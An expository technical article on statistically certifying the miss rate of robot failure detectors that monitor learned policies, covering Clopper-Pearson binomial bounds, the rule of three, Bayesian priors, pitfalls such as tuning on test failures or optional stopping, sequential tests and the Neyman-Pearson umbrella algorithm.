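# Certifying a robot failure detector's miss rate from a small number of labeled failures

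## What a failure detector does and what its miss rate is

A robot failure detector is a program that monitors a robot during a task and raises an alarm when the attempt seems to be going wrong, so that the robot can stop, try again or hand over to a person. Engineers mostly attach these detectors to learned policies, which are neural networks trained on recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Learned policies fail often, and no detector catches every failure, so anyone who relies on a detector needs to know its miss rate, the share of failures it misses. Nobody can observe the true miss rate directly, but a few dozen recorded failures can be enough to prove an upper limit on it. How low that limit can go depends on the number of failures, and the limit holds only under certain assumptions.

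### From a rollout to an alarm

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm attempt eight tabletop tasks, including "put the mushroom on the plate". The arm was controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that repeatedly takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short chunk of movements until the attempt ends. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and a person or a program labels it a success or a failure afterwards. The model had been trained on 510 demonstrations of the eight tasks, 50 of them with the mushroom, but 254 of its 399 rollouts failed. More than half of those failures were failed grasps.

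At every step, the detector computes a failure score that is higher when failure looks more likely. VLA-TuG, the detector of Podolinsky and colleagues, is a small recurrent network that computes a score between 0 and 1 from the policy's internal activations. FIPER (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*) combines a score for how unfamiliar the camera images are with one for how much the policy's candidate movements disagree. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares each new chunk of movements with the unexecuted remainder of the previous one, since a failing policy tends to keep changing its plan. The statistics are the same wherever the score comes from, and the score need not be a probability.

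The alarm goes off at the first step when the score reaches a threshold, h. In one mushroom rollout, the gripper missed the mushroom and hit the table. With the detector on, the score crossed the threshold before the grasp and the policy paused. A correction then moved the wrist camera towards the mushroom, and the grasp succeeded.

### One rollout, one data point

On that arm the policy took a step about every 0.12 seconds, so ten seconds of motion yield about eighty scores. These scores are correlated, because neighbouring ones come from nearly identical images, the recurrent network carries its state forward, and a gripper in the wrong place at one step is usually still there at the next. A single undetected failure can therefore produce eighty low scores, which should not be counted as eighty separate observations.

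The user needs to know whether the alarm went off at any point in the rollout. It goes off exactly when the maximum score, M, reaches h, so one number per rollout is enough. *SAFE* (2025), a detector for vision-language-action models, also ranks rollouts by their maximum score. Its real-robot data contain 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. An attempt at putting a marker into a cup lasts 400 timesteps, so the 30 failures at that task span 12,000 timesteps but provide only 30 data points. Some detectors, including SAFE, use a threshold that changes during a rollout. The same reduction works for them if M is the maximum of the score minus the threshold.

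A rollout's maximum score never decreases as the rollout continues, so longer rollouts have more chances to trigger the alarm. This matters in simulators that end a rollout when the task is done, because failures then always run to the time limit. *SAFE* points out that a score that only counted elapsed time would then separate successes from failures perfectly. The resulting miss rate would look excellent but be of little use to an operator, who wants the alarm before time runs out.

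### Misses, false alarms and late alarms

The miss rate is the probability that a failed rollout gets no alarm, P(M < h | failure). Much of the literature reports its complement, the true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the probability that a successful rollout gets an alarm, P(M ≥ h | success). How often misses and false alarms occur overall also depends on how often the policy fails. At a 10% miss rate, a policy that fails as often as the one above has about six silent failures in every hundred attempts, while a policy that fails once in fifty attempts has one in every five hundred.

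A stricter definition of a miss takes timing into account. Podolinsky and colleagues define the failure onset as the earliest point at which the responsible mistake becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, the point at which a human operator would take over. For failed grasps on the real arm, the onset came 4.7 seconds into the rollout on average. An alarm two seconds after the onset still counts as a detection under the ordinary definition, though the mushroom is already out of reach. An early miss is a failed rollout with no alarm by the onset. Counting early misses therefore requires only the maximum score up to the onset. That maximum can't exceed the maximum over the whole rollout, so the early miss rate is at least as high as the ordinary miss rate at every threshold.

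Published miss rates do not always count detections the same way. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) counts a failure as detected only if the score exceeds the threshold at or after the onset, and reports earlier alarms separately. Under this rule, an alarm that sounds a second before the onset and then stops is a miss, though a rule that accepts early alarms would count it as a detection.

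Suppose now that ten failed and ten successful rollouts of the mushroom task have the following maximum scores (the numbers are invented).

| Group | Maximum scores of the ten rollouts |
|---|---|
| Failures, whole rollout | 0.31, 0.48, 0.56, 0.63, 0.70, 0.77, 0.82, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97 |
| The same failures, up to the onset | 0.22, 0.41, 0.52, 0.38, 0.66, 0.71, 0.45, 0.85, 0.74, 0.90 |
| Successes, whole rollout | 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.24, 0.28, 0.35, 0.42, 0.51, 0.60, 0.74 |

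Counting the scores on either side of h gives the errors at each threshold:

| Threshold h | Misses | Early misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.65 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.80 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. No threshold can eliminate both errors, because the scores of successes and failures overlap; only a better score could. The same tradeoff appeared when Römer and colleagues kept the FIPER detector's two scores and changed only how they set the thresholds. Averaged over five tasks, one method missed 41% of failures and raised false alarms on 13% of successes, while another missed 9% and raised false alarms on 35%.

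### Why successful rollouts cannot bound the miss rate

Most published detectors set their threshold using only successful rollouts. The simplest method, a form of conformal calibration, sorts the maximum scores of m held-out successes and sets the threshold just above the k-th smallest, where k is (m + 1)(1 − a) rounded up and a is the false-alarm rate the user will tolerate. A new success is equally likely to land at any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so it reaches the threshold with probability at most a. With the ten successes above and a = 0.2, k is 9 and the threshold lies just above 0.60, where the detector misses three of the ten failures. If every failure score were 0.2 lower, the detector would miss six, but the threshold and the false-alarm guarantee would not change because the calculation uses no failures. *SAFE* trains its score on both failures and successes but sets its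 threshold on successes alone, so its guarantee covers only false alarms. Römer and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for FIPER and add that a guarantee about failures would require failure data.

The practice persists in recent work. *ReAP* (2026) calibrates on successful rollouts, and Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, calibrate on expert demonstrations. Seligmann and colleagues note that collecting failures is costly and potentially unsafe, and Römer and colleagues add that the range of possible failures is vast. These are good reasons not to depend on failure examples for training, but weaker reasons not to use them for checking the finished detector, since testing an imperfect policy produces failures without anyone staging them. Labels need not be expensive either. Podolinsky and colleagues had a commercial video model label their rollouts for about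 one cent per failure, and used the labeled failures to bound early misses together with false alarms. Cheap labels can be wrong, however, and their errors affect any bound computed from them.

### Target, risk, certificate and exchangeability

Calibration failures are the n labeled failures used to compute a threshold or a bound. The detector must not have been trained on them, because a network tends to score rollouts it was trained on more accurately than new ones. Römer and colleagues say that their proposition strictly requires separate sets for training and calibration, but they use the same successes for both in FIPER.

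The target α is the largest miss rate the user will accept. It should come from the cost of a silent failure, and the user should fix it before looking at the calibration scores. (Several of the works above use the letter α for the tolerated false-alarm rate instead.)

The risk δ is the maximum allowed probability that the certified bound is false, taken over the random draw of calibration failures. It is needed because any finite sample can be unrepresentative. For example, all thirty recorded failures may happen to be easy to detect. If many laboratories each collected their own failures and ran the same procedure with δ = 0.1, in the long run at most one in ten would certify a false bound.

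A certificate is a statement that the miss rate is at most α, made by a procedure that errs with probability at most δ. Any particular certificate is either true or false, so δ bounds how often the procedure errs, not the probability that a given certificate is false.

Rollouts are exchangeable if the probability of a sequence does not depend on its order (*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, 2026). For a failure detector, this means that swapping the next failure in deployment with any calibration failure would not change the probability of the sequence. Independent draws from one unchanging source are always exchangeable. The coin-tossing calculation below needs this stronger condition of independence and an unchanging source, which a worn gripper or a new set of objects can undermine.

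### Tossing a biased coin

The only probability theory required is that of a biased coin. Let it land heads with probability p, toss it n times and call the number of heads K. Any particular sequence with k heads has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, because independent probabilities multiply. The number of such sequences is C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!), the number of ways to choose which k tosses come up heads. Hence

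P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This is the binomial distribution. For three tosses with p = 0.1, the probability of no heads is 0.9³ = 0.729. A single head can come on the first, second or third toss, so its probability is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243. Two heads have probability 0.027 and three have 0.001, and the four probabilities add up to 1. The probability of at most k heads, P(K ≤ k), is the sum of the probabilities of 0 through k heads.

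Each calibration failure is like a coin toss in which heads is a miss and the probability of heads, p, is the unknown miss rate. The comparison holds if the failures are independent draws from one source, each rollout counts as one toss, and the user fixed the detector and its threshold before looking at the failures. Choosing the threshold to suit the recorded failures can make the miss rate look lower than it is.

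Suppose the true miss rate p is 10% and n is 30. The expected number of misses is three, but the probability of exactly three is only 0.24. The probabilities of zero, one and two misses are 0.04, 0.14 and 0.23. The observed share of misses is therefore an unreliable estimate of p. A detector with a true miss rate of 20% would still miss three or fewer of its 30 failures with probability 0.12, so a user who counts three misses and reports a miss rate of 10% has not ruled out a true rate of 20%.

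## Bounding the miss rate of a detector whose threshold is already set

Three misses among 30 failures do not rule out a true miss rate of 20%. The probability of three or fewer misses is only 0.037 at a true rate of 25%, and about 0.0003 at 40%, which makes a rate of 40% hard to believe. The upper limit is the highest miss rate at which the probability of seeing so few misses is still at least δ, the chosen risk. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) defined such limits by how often the resulting predictions come true in repeated samples, and supplied charts for looking them up.

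### Deriving the exact limit

Suppose an engineer freezes the detector, including its network, its score and its threshold, and then runs it on n new failures, of which it misses k. Write Bin(n, p) for the number of heads in n tosses of the biased coin. If the true miss rate were p, the probability of seeing at most k misses would be

P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

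This probability falls as p rises. Suppose each failure gets a random number between 0 and 1 and counts as a miss when its number is below p. Raising p without changing the numbers can only turn detections into misses, so "at most k misses" becomes less likely.

The user now rejects every rate p at which the probability is below δ. Because the probability only falls, the rejected rates all lie above a single cutoff, and that cutoff is the Clopper-Pearson upper limit:

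U = the largest p for which P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

When k is less than n, the probability falls smoothly from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1, so U is the one rate at which it equals δ. When the detector misses all n failures, no rate is rejected and U is 1. For three misses in 30 failures and δ = 0.05, U is 23.9%.

We still have to show that U lies below the true miss rate with probability at most δ. Let p be the true rate and K the number of misses. U is below p exactly when the user has rejected p, which happens when K is so low that P(Bin(n, p) ≤ K) < δ. Let c be the largest count with P(Bin(n, p) ≤ c) < δ. Then U is below p exactly when K ≤ c, which has probability P(Bin(n, p) ≤ c) < δ. If no such count exists, U is never below p. The argument is exact for every n and p. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the mirror-image proof for a lower limit.

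A user with a target miss rate α can check it without solving for U, because U ≤ α exactly when P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its entire method on this fact. For a target of 10% and one miss in 50 failures, the probability is 0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ = 0.034, which is below δ = 0.05, so the detector is certified. With two misses in 50, the probability is 0.112 and the certification fails.

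The random numbers also yield the form that software uses. Sort them from smallest to largest. There are at most k misses exactly when the (k + 1)-th smallest number is p or more, and the (k + 1)-th smallest of n such numbers follows a known distribution, Beta(k + 1, n − k). Hence, for k < n,

U = the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

In a spreadsheet, the bound for δ = 0.05 is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k). *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same relationship to bound a control policy's failure rate, treating the policy as a black box. As *RubricWorld* (2026) notes, the Beta quantile is only a way of computing the bound here. It does not represent a belief about the unknown rate, as a Beta distribution can in Bayesian statistics.

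Many programs return a two-sided interval by default. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the usual definition, which puts half of the allowed error at each end. The top of a two-sided 95% interval is therefore a one-sided 97.5% limit. With no misses in 30 failures, it is 11.6%, while the one-sided 95% limit is 9.5%. The higher figure is safe but looser than necessary, and it is unsafe to choose between the two after seeing the count. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, treated certain counts specially until August 2007, when its maintainer removed the feature because coverage fell below 95% for some true rates.

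### When the detector misses nothing

With k = 0 the sum has a single term, (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to δ gives

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

Since δ^(1/n) = e^(ln(δ)/n) and 1 − e⁻ˣ ≤ x, the upper limit 1 − δ^(1/n) is never more than −ln(δ)/n. For δ = 0.05, −ln(δ) is 2.996, so the 95% upper limit after n trials without an event is about 3/n, an approximation known as the "rule of three".

| Failures n | Exact limit, no misses | Rule of three | Exact limit, one miss |
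|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 21.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 14.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 9.1% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, but only for n above 30. Above 30, according to *The First Positive* (2022), the rule agrees with the exact limit to the nearest percentage point. For smaller samples it is conservative, but it exceeds the exact limit by four percentage points at n = 10, so the exact formula is worth using.

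The numerator of 3 applies at δ = 0.05. It is 2.3 at δ = 0.1 and 4.6 at δ = 0.01. With no misses in 30 failures, the exact upper limits on the miss rate at these two values of δ are 7.4% and 14.2%, respectively. Catching ten out of ten failures is weak evidence at any of the three values, because a detector that misses one failure in four would do so with probability 0.056.

### The counts reported for RoboMonitor

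Papers seldom give confidence limits for detection rates, but they often report the counts needed to calculate them. RoboMonitor is a detector that takes in camera images and passes its predictions to a program that chooses the robot's next skill or starts a recovery. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested it in 40 trials of a real two-armed robot packing reels and 40 simulated trials of sorting tools. It detected 15 of 18 failures in the real task (83.3%) and 11 of 12 in the simulated one (91.7%). The paper gives no confidence limits, so the limits below are new calculations from its counts.

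With three misses in 18 failures, a miss rate of p = 0.377 gives probabilities of 0.0002, 0.0022, 0.0112 and 0.0361 for zero, one, two and three misses. These sum to 0.0497, just under 0.05, so the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 37.7%. With one miss in 12, p = 0.34 gives 0.0068 + 0.0422 = 0.049 for zero or one miss, and the limit is 33.9%. The observed miss rates of 17% and 8% differ by a factor of two, but the limits are only four points apart because the simulated task had fewer failures. Pooling the tasks gives four misses in 30 and a limit of 28%, but that limit applies to a mixture of 18 real and 12 simulated failures, which the detector won't face in deployment.

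The limits also assume independence, which may not hold here. Ajith and colleagues count failure events, not failed trials, and a robot that recovers from one failure can fail again in the same trial, with the same reel in the same awkward position. Recovery also depends on detection, so a missed failure may end the trial while a detected one can be followed by others. The number of events therefore depends partly on the detector. Counting only the first failure in each trial would remove both problems but reduce n.

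### Why the exact limit runs high

The proof above shows that the error probability is at most δ. It is usually well below δ because the number of misses has to be a whole number. With 30 failures and δ = 0.05, the lowest possible limit is 9.5%, for no misses, and the next is 14.9%, for one. If the true miss rate is 9%, the limit can't be too low. If it is 10%, the limit is too low only when the detector misses nothing, which has probability 0.042. At 14%, the limit is still too low only when there are no misses, and the probability of that is 0.011.

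Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and, for samples of 40 or fewer, recommend either the Wilson interval or one derived from a Bayesian prior, both of which are shorter. But they judge intervals largely by length and average performance over all true rates. They make an exception for users who insist that coverage never fall below the stated level, which is what a certificate guarantees. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulators also insist on this.

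The textbook alternative is the normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate. For a one-sided 95% limit this is k/n + 1.645 × √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n). When k is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the limit is 0% even if only one failure was tested. With one miss in 30 failures, the limit is 8.7%. A detector with a true miss rate of 10% has an 18% chance of missing at most one failure in 30, so the limit falls below the true rate 18% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Larger samples do not reliably fix this. Brown and colleagues calculate that, at a true rate of 0.5%, the two-sided 95% version has coverage of 94.5% at n = 591 and 79.2% at n = 592.

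Wilson's interval does much better, because it uses the standard error that each candidate rate would imply instead of the one estimated from the data. Its one-sided 95% limit for no misses in 30 failures is 8.3%. A detector with a true miss rate of 8.5% has a 0.070 probability of missing none of the 30, and the Wilson limit is then below the true rate. An engineer comparing prototypes could reasonably ignore the small excess over 5%, but a certificate claiming 95% confidence would be wrong more often than it states. Clopper-Pearson limits keep the error probability at or below 5% at every true rate, and Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use them to bound the probabilities of a perception network's outputs. Approximate one-sided limits are especially prone to error because, as *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for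 a proportion* (2009) points out, the skewness of the binomial distribution near zero makes them harder to get right.

The same example shows that the exact limit for a clean record cannot be lowered. Suppose the limit for no misses in 30 were some b below 9.5%. A detector whose true miss rate lay between b and 9.5% would produce a clean record with probability above 0.05, so the limit would be false more than 5% of the time.

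### What a Bayesian calculation changes

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the miss rate before the test, and updates it with the data. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the detector misses k of n failures, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(k + a, n − k + b). The 95% quantile of the posterior is an upper limit on the miss rate. This limit is more natural to interpret than a certificate because, given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that this particular detector's miss rate is below it.

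The limit depends on the prior. For a clean record on 30 failures, a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives a limit of 9.2%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which statisticians also regard as noninformative, gives 6.2%. However, the Jeffreys limit is not guaranteed to hold at the stated confidence for every true miss rate. If the true rate is 7%, the detector produces a clean record with probability 0.11, and the limit is then false.

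*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) treats such conflicts as a reason to use real prior knowledge, which for the robot could be the detector's record in simulation or on an earlier version of the policy. If the detector catches all 30 labeled failures, a Beta(1, 19) prior gives a Beta(1, 49) posterior and a limit of 5.9%, the same limit the Clopper-Pearson formula gives for a detector that catches all of 49 failures. The prior therefore has the same effect as adding 19 detected failures that never happened on this robot. That may be fair if the simulator is good, but a safety reviewer who doubts the simulator has no reason to accept any of the 19.

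The same work warns against using an upper limit in further calculations, such as estimating how many silent failures to expect next month. Under the uniform prior, the posterior mean is 1/32, or about 3%, while the 95% limit is three times as high. An operator who planned with the limit would staff for a near-worst case while believing it to be the expected one. The posterior is better for this estimate because it covers all the plausible rates, while a certificate gives only the upper end of the range.

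### Tuning on the test failures

The derivation assumes that each failure is missed independently with the same fixed probability, which requires a threshold that doesn't depend on those failures. If an engineer adjusts the threshold until few of the recorded failures go undetected, the number of misses no longer follows a binomial distribution with a fixed rate, and the formula no longer gives a valid bound. A threshold placed at a rank among the failure scores can still be certified if the rank was chosen beforehand, but this requires a separate proof, the one behind the umbrella algorithm. Priye and colleagues require the score function and the order in which to try candidate thresholds to be fixed before the certification sample is drawn.

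The simplest protection is to choose the threshold with some failures and compute the bound with others. *SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) built a gate that decides whether to release a restored inspection image automatically or send it to a person. The paper used about 30% of its calibration images to choose the gate's threshold and the other 70% to compute exact binomial bounds. For a robot with 60 recorded failures, the same split would leave 42 for the bound and raise the lowest attainable upper limit on the miss rate from 4.9% to 6.9%.

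Splitting the data does not help if a team certifies several detectors and keeps the one that passes. Suppose a team trains five detectors, each with a true miss rate slightly above 10%, and tests each on its own 30 failures. A detector that catches all 30 is certified at a 10% miss rate with δ = 0.05, and each detector has a 4.2% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of the five passes is 19%, and the team would then deploy a detector whose true miss rate is above the certified limit. Yang and Wang's main policy passed in one of five training repetitions, but they reported all five results and did not select the passing version for deployment. To keep the certificate valid, a team can choose the detector on other data or divide δ by the number of detectors tested, which with five detectors means testing each at 0.01.

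### Testing until the result looks good

Failures arrive one at a time, so an engineer will naturally recompute the limit after each one. Say the target is 10%, δ is 0.05, and the engineer will stop as soon as the limit is at or below the target. The engineer can first stop at the 29th failure, if the detector has missed none, and later at 46 failures with one miss, 61 with two, 76 with three, or 89 with four.

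Each of these tests alone has less than a 5% chance of passing a detector whose true miss rate is just above 10%. But the engineer can use all of them. The first test passes such a detector with probability 4.7%, and the later ones add 2.5, 1.8, 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points by passing detectors that failed every earlier test. By the 89th labeled failure, the chance of a false certificate is 11.5%, more than twice the stated 5% risk, and further testing increases it.

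Adding failures to a test after seeing a miss rarely looks like cheating. A team might plan to test on 30 failures, see one miss, and run 20 more "to get a clearer picture", when it would have stopped and published if there had been no misses. The harm comes entirely from letting the misses decide when to stop. Stopping because the money ran out or the gripper broke is harmless, provided that the breakdown had nothing to do with what the detector had caught. For the same reason, a team may fix the number of rollouts in advance, without knowing how many will fail, and apply the formula to however many failures occur.

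The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size before testing and calculate the limit once. If the team wants the option of stopping early, it can plan the looks in advance and divide δ among them. With two looks, after 30 and 60 failures, each at 0.025, the limit is 11.6% at the first look and 6.0% at the second if the detector misses none. A single look after 60 failures, using the full δ of 0.05, would have given 4.9%.

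A sequential test removes the need for a schedule. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) built one in *Beyond Binary Success* for comparing two robot policies. They note that such evaluations often consist of only 10 to 60 trials. Their test starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by a factor above 1 if the new policy did better and below 1 if it did worse. The evaluator may check the evidence after every trial and declares the new policy better once it reaches 1/δ. On existing evaluation data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests.

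The idea carries over to miss rates. Certifying a target of 10% means multiplying the evidence, which starts at 1, by 0.98/0.90 = 1.089 after each detected failure and by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 after each miss. The 2% in these ratios is a guess at the detector's true miss rate. A bad guess slows certification but doesn't make it invalid. If the true miss rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, and if it is higher the average is below 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow in either case. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, because otherwise stopping at 20 would give an average above the starting value of 1.

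A detector that misses no failures passes this test at the 36th failure, while a fixed-size test needs 29. With one miss, the numbers are 56 and 46. This test lets the engineer check the result after every failure and keep testing after early misses, and the risk of a false certificate stays at 5%. A fixed-size test is still the better choice for a team that knows exactly how many failures it can collect.

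## Choosing the threshold from labeled failures: the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm

The exact binomial bound needs a fixed threshold, but a new detector has only a failure score. The engineer wants the highest threshold that still keeps the miss rate below the target, since that gives the fewest false alarms. The engineer can use one set of labeled failures both to choose that threshold and to certify its miss rate.

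### Capping one error and minimizing the other

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built their theory of hypothesis testing on a simple rule: cap the probability of the more serious error, then make the other error as small as possible. Neyman-Pearson classification applies the rule to classifiers. For a failure detector, the problem is to

minimize P(M ≥ h | success) subject to P(M < h | failure) ≤ α.

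Most classifiers are instead trained to minimize the overall error rate, which weights the two types of error by how often failures and successes occur. This is a poor objective for a robot failure detector. If the policy fails once in fifty attempts, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 98% of the time but misses every failure.

Minimizing wrong decisions and capping the miss rate lead to different thresholds even when failures and successes are equally common. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) illustrates this with two normal distributions. If we mirror the example so that higher scores mean failure, failure scores have mean 2 and success scores have mean 0, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1 gives the fewest wrong decisions, missing 16% of failures and raising false alarms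 on 16% of successes. Capping the miss rate at 5% requires lowering the threshold to 0.355, which raises the false alarm rate to 36%.

Another approach is to assign a cost to each type of error and minimize the expected cost. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, point out that every cap corresponds to some pair of costs if the score distributions are known. They still prefer a cap because users often cannot justify specific costs. For example, an operator who can't assign a cost to a silent failure may well know that missing one failure in twenty is too many.

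### Which way the score points

The statistical literature numbers the two classes 0 and 1, where class 0 is the one whose errors matter more. Misclassifying a class 0 item is a type I error. For a failure detector, class 0 consists of the failures, so the type I error is the miss rate and the type II error is the false-alarm rate. Engineers often reverse the terms, using "type I error" to mean a false alarm. Fan and colleagues avoid the words "false positive" and "false negative" when they develop their algorithm, because the prioritized class can be either positive or negative.

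The score direction is reversed as well. Tong and colleagues use a score that is higher for class 1, which here means success, while a failure score M is higher for failures. The engineer must therefore give the algorithm −M instead of M, or count ranks from the bottom instead of the top, as the formulas below do. Suppose an engineer labels failures as class 0 but passes in M unchanged, with 60 failures and α = δ = 0.05. The algorithm returns the highest of the 60 scores as the threshold and guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of failures score above it. If the detector raises an alarm above that threshold, the certificate is an upper limit on its detection rate instead of its miss rate.

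### The algorithm

In robot terms, the umbrella algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the labeled failures at random into two groups. Each rollout goes entirely into one group.
2. Train the scorer on the first group together with the successes.
3. Compute the maximum score M of each of the n failures in the second group, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. Call the r-th lowest M₍ᵣ₎.
4. For each rank r, compute v(r) = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ r − 1). Take the largest r for which v(r) ≤ δ and set the threshold to M₍ᵣ₎. If even v(1) is above δ, abstain.

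The violation probability v(r) is the chance that the true miss rate at M₍ᵣ₎ is above α. It increases with r, and the largest acceptable rank gives the highest threshold and therefore the fewest false alarms. The algorithm is called "umbrella" because it works with any method that outputs a score, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. The rank depends only on n, α and δ, so an engineer can calculate it before recording any failures. At α = δ = 0.05, the algorithm returns no threshold if there are fewer than 59 calibration failures.

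In the mushroom example, with its ten invented failures, the choice of M affects how many successes trigger an alarm. The lowest whole-rollout score among the failures is 0.31. Setting the threshold there certifies a miss rate of at most 25.9% with δ = 0.05, and five of the ten successes trigger an alarm. If the alarm must come by the failure onset, the engineer instead sorts the maxima up to the onset, the lowest of which is 0.22. Setting the threshold there gives the same 25.9% bound, now on the rate of failures with no alarm by the onset, and seven of the ten successes trigger an alarm.

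### Why the scorer does not matter to the guarantee

To prove this, let q be the score that a fraction α of all possible failures fall below. We don't know q, but it exists if the score is continuous. Raising the threshold can only add misses, so the true miss rate at M₍ᵣ₎ is above α exactly when M₍ᵣ₎ is above q, which happens exactly when at most r − 1 of the n calibration failures score below q. Each failure scores below q with probability α, independently of the others, so the number that do follows the binomial distribution with n trials and probability α. The chance that the true miss rate is above α is therefore P(Bin(n, α) ≤ r − 1).

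The guarantee on the miss rate holds for any scorer, even one that outputs random numbers. With 60 failures and the threshold at the lowest failure score, a random scorer would raise false alarms on about 98% of successes. A better scorer would raise fewer false alarms.

Like the bound for a fixed threshold, this guarantee requires independent failures from one source. Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave dependent data to later work. Thirty failures recorded in one afternoon with the same misaligned camera are probably not independent.

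Scores can tie, for example when the program rounds them or when a random forest outputs the share of its trees that vote for failure. The guarantee still holds if the alarm goes off whenever the score equals or exceeds the threshold. Let q now be the highest threshold with a true miss rate of at most α. The probability that a failure scores q or less is then at least α, so having at most r − 1 such failures is no more likely than it is without ties, and v(r) is an upper limit on the violation probability instead of its exact value. The guarantee fails if the alarm goes off only when the score is strictly above the threshold. Suppose one failure in five scores exactly 0.3 and none scores lower. With 60 calibration failures, the lowest score is almost certainly 0.3, and the strict rule with that threshold would miss 20% of failures.

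### Sixty failures and a 5% target

Suppose an engineer has 60 calibration failures and sets α = δ = 0.05. Three misses out of 60 is 5%, so the engineer might allow three and put the threshold at the fourth-lowest score. The table gives the violation probability v(r) for this rank and the three below it, and its last column gives the exact binomial bound for the same number of misses.

| Threshold | Misses among the 60 | Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% | Miss rate certified at δ = 0.05 |
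|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0 | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| Second lowest | 1 | 19.2% | 7.7% |
| Third lowest | 2 | 41.7% | 10.1% |
| Fourth lowest | 3 | 64.7% | 12.4% |

Suppose the target is a miss rate of at most 5%, and 60 failures have been recorded. The natural approach is to set the threshold so that the detector misses 5% of them, or 3 failures, but the true miss rate then exceeds the target with a probability of about 65%. Of the 60 failure scores, only the lowest brings that probability below 5% when used as the threshold. The umbrella algorithm therefore chooses the lowest score, and the detector catches all 60 recorded failures.

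This caution increases false alarms. With the bell-curve scores, the ideal threshold for a 5% miss rate raises false alarms on 36% of successes. The lowest of 60 failure scores is usually well below that threshold, and using it gives a median false-alarm rate of 61% across possible calibration sets. With 500 calibration failures, the algorithm can use the 17th-lowest score, and the median drops to about 43%. Extra failures therefore reduce false alarms even when the certified bound on the miss rate stays at 5%.

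### How often the naive threshold fails

Tong and colleagues tested the naive rule in a simulation with the same bell curves. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 scores each, with both classes equally likely. In each data set, they chose the threshold that minimized the second error while keeping the observed type I error at or below 5%. The true type I error was below 5% for only about half of the classifiers. This follows from the binomial formula, because with 500 items in the prioritized class, the naive rule allows 25 errors and the violation probability is 55%. Larger samples bring the naive threshold closer to the correct value, but it is still about as likely to be too high as too low.

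With five-fold cross-validation on the prioritized class, again only about half of the classifiers met the target. This simulation involved no training, so the average error over the five equal parts was simply the error over the whole sample. Cross-validation can remove the optimism that comes from training and testing on the same data, but it adds no safety margin for an unlucky sample. On the same data sets, the umbrella algorithm kept the type I error below 5% with the guaranteed probability of at least 95%.

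In a second simulation, the researchers chose thresholds as engineers often do for detectors, from a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the two error rates at every threshold. They drew the curve from separate test data and picked the point with the highest observed error that did not exceed 5%. About 30% of these classifiers had a true error above 5%.

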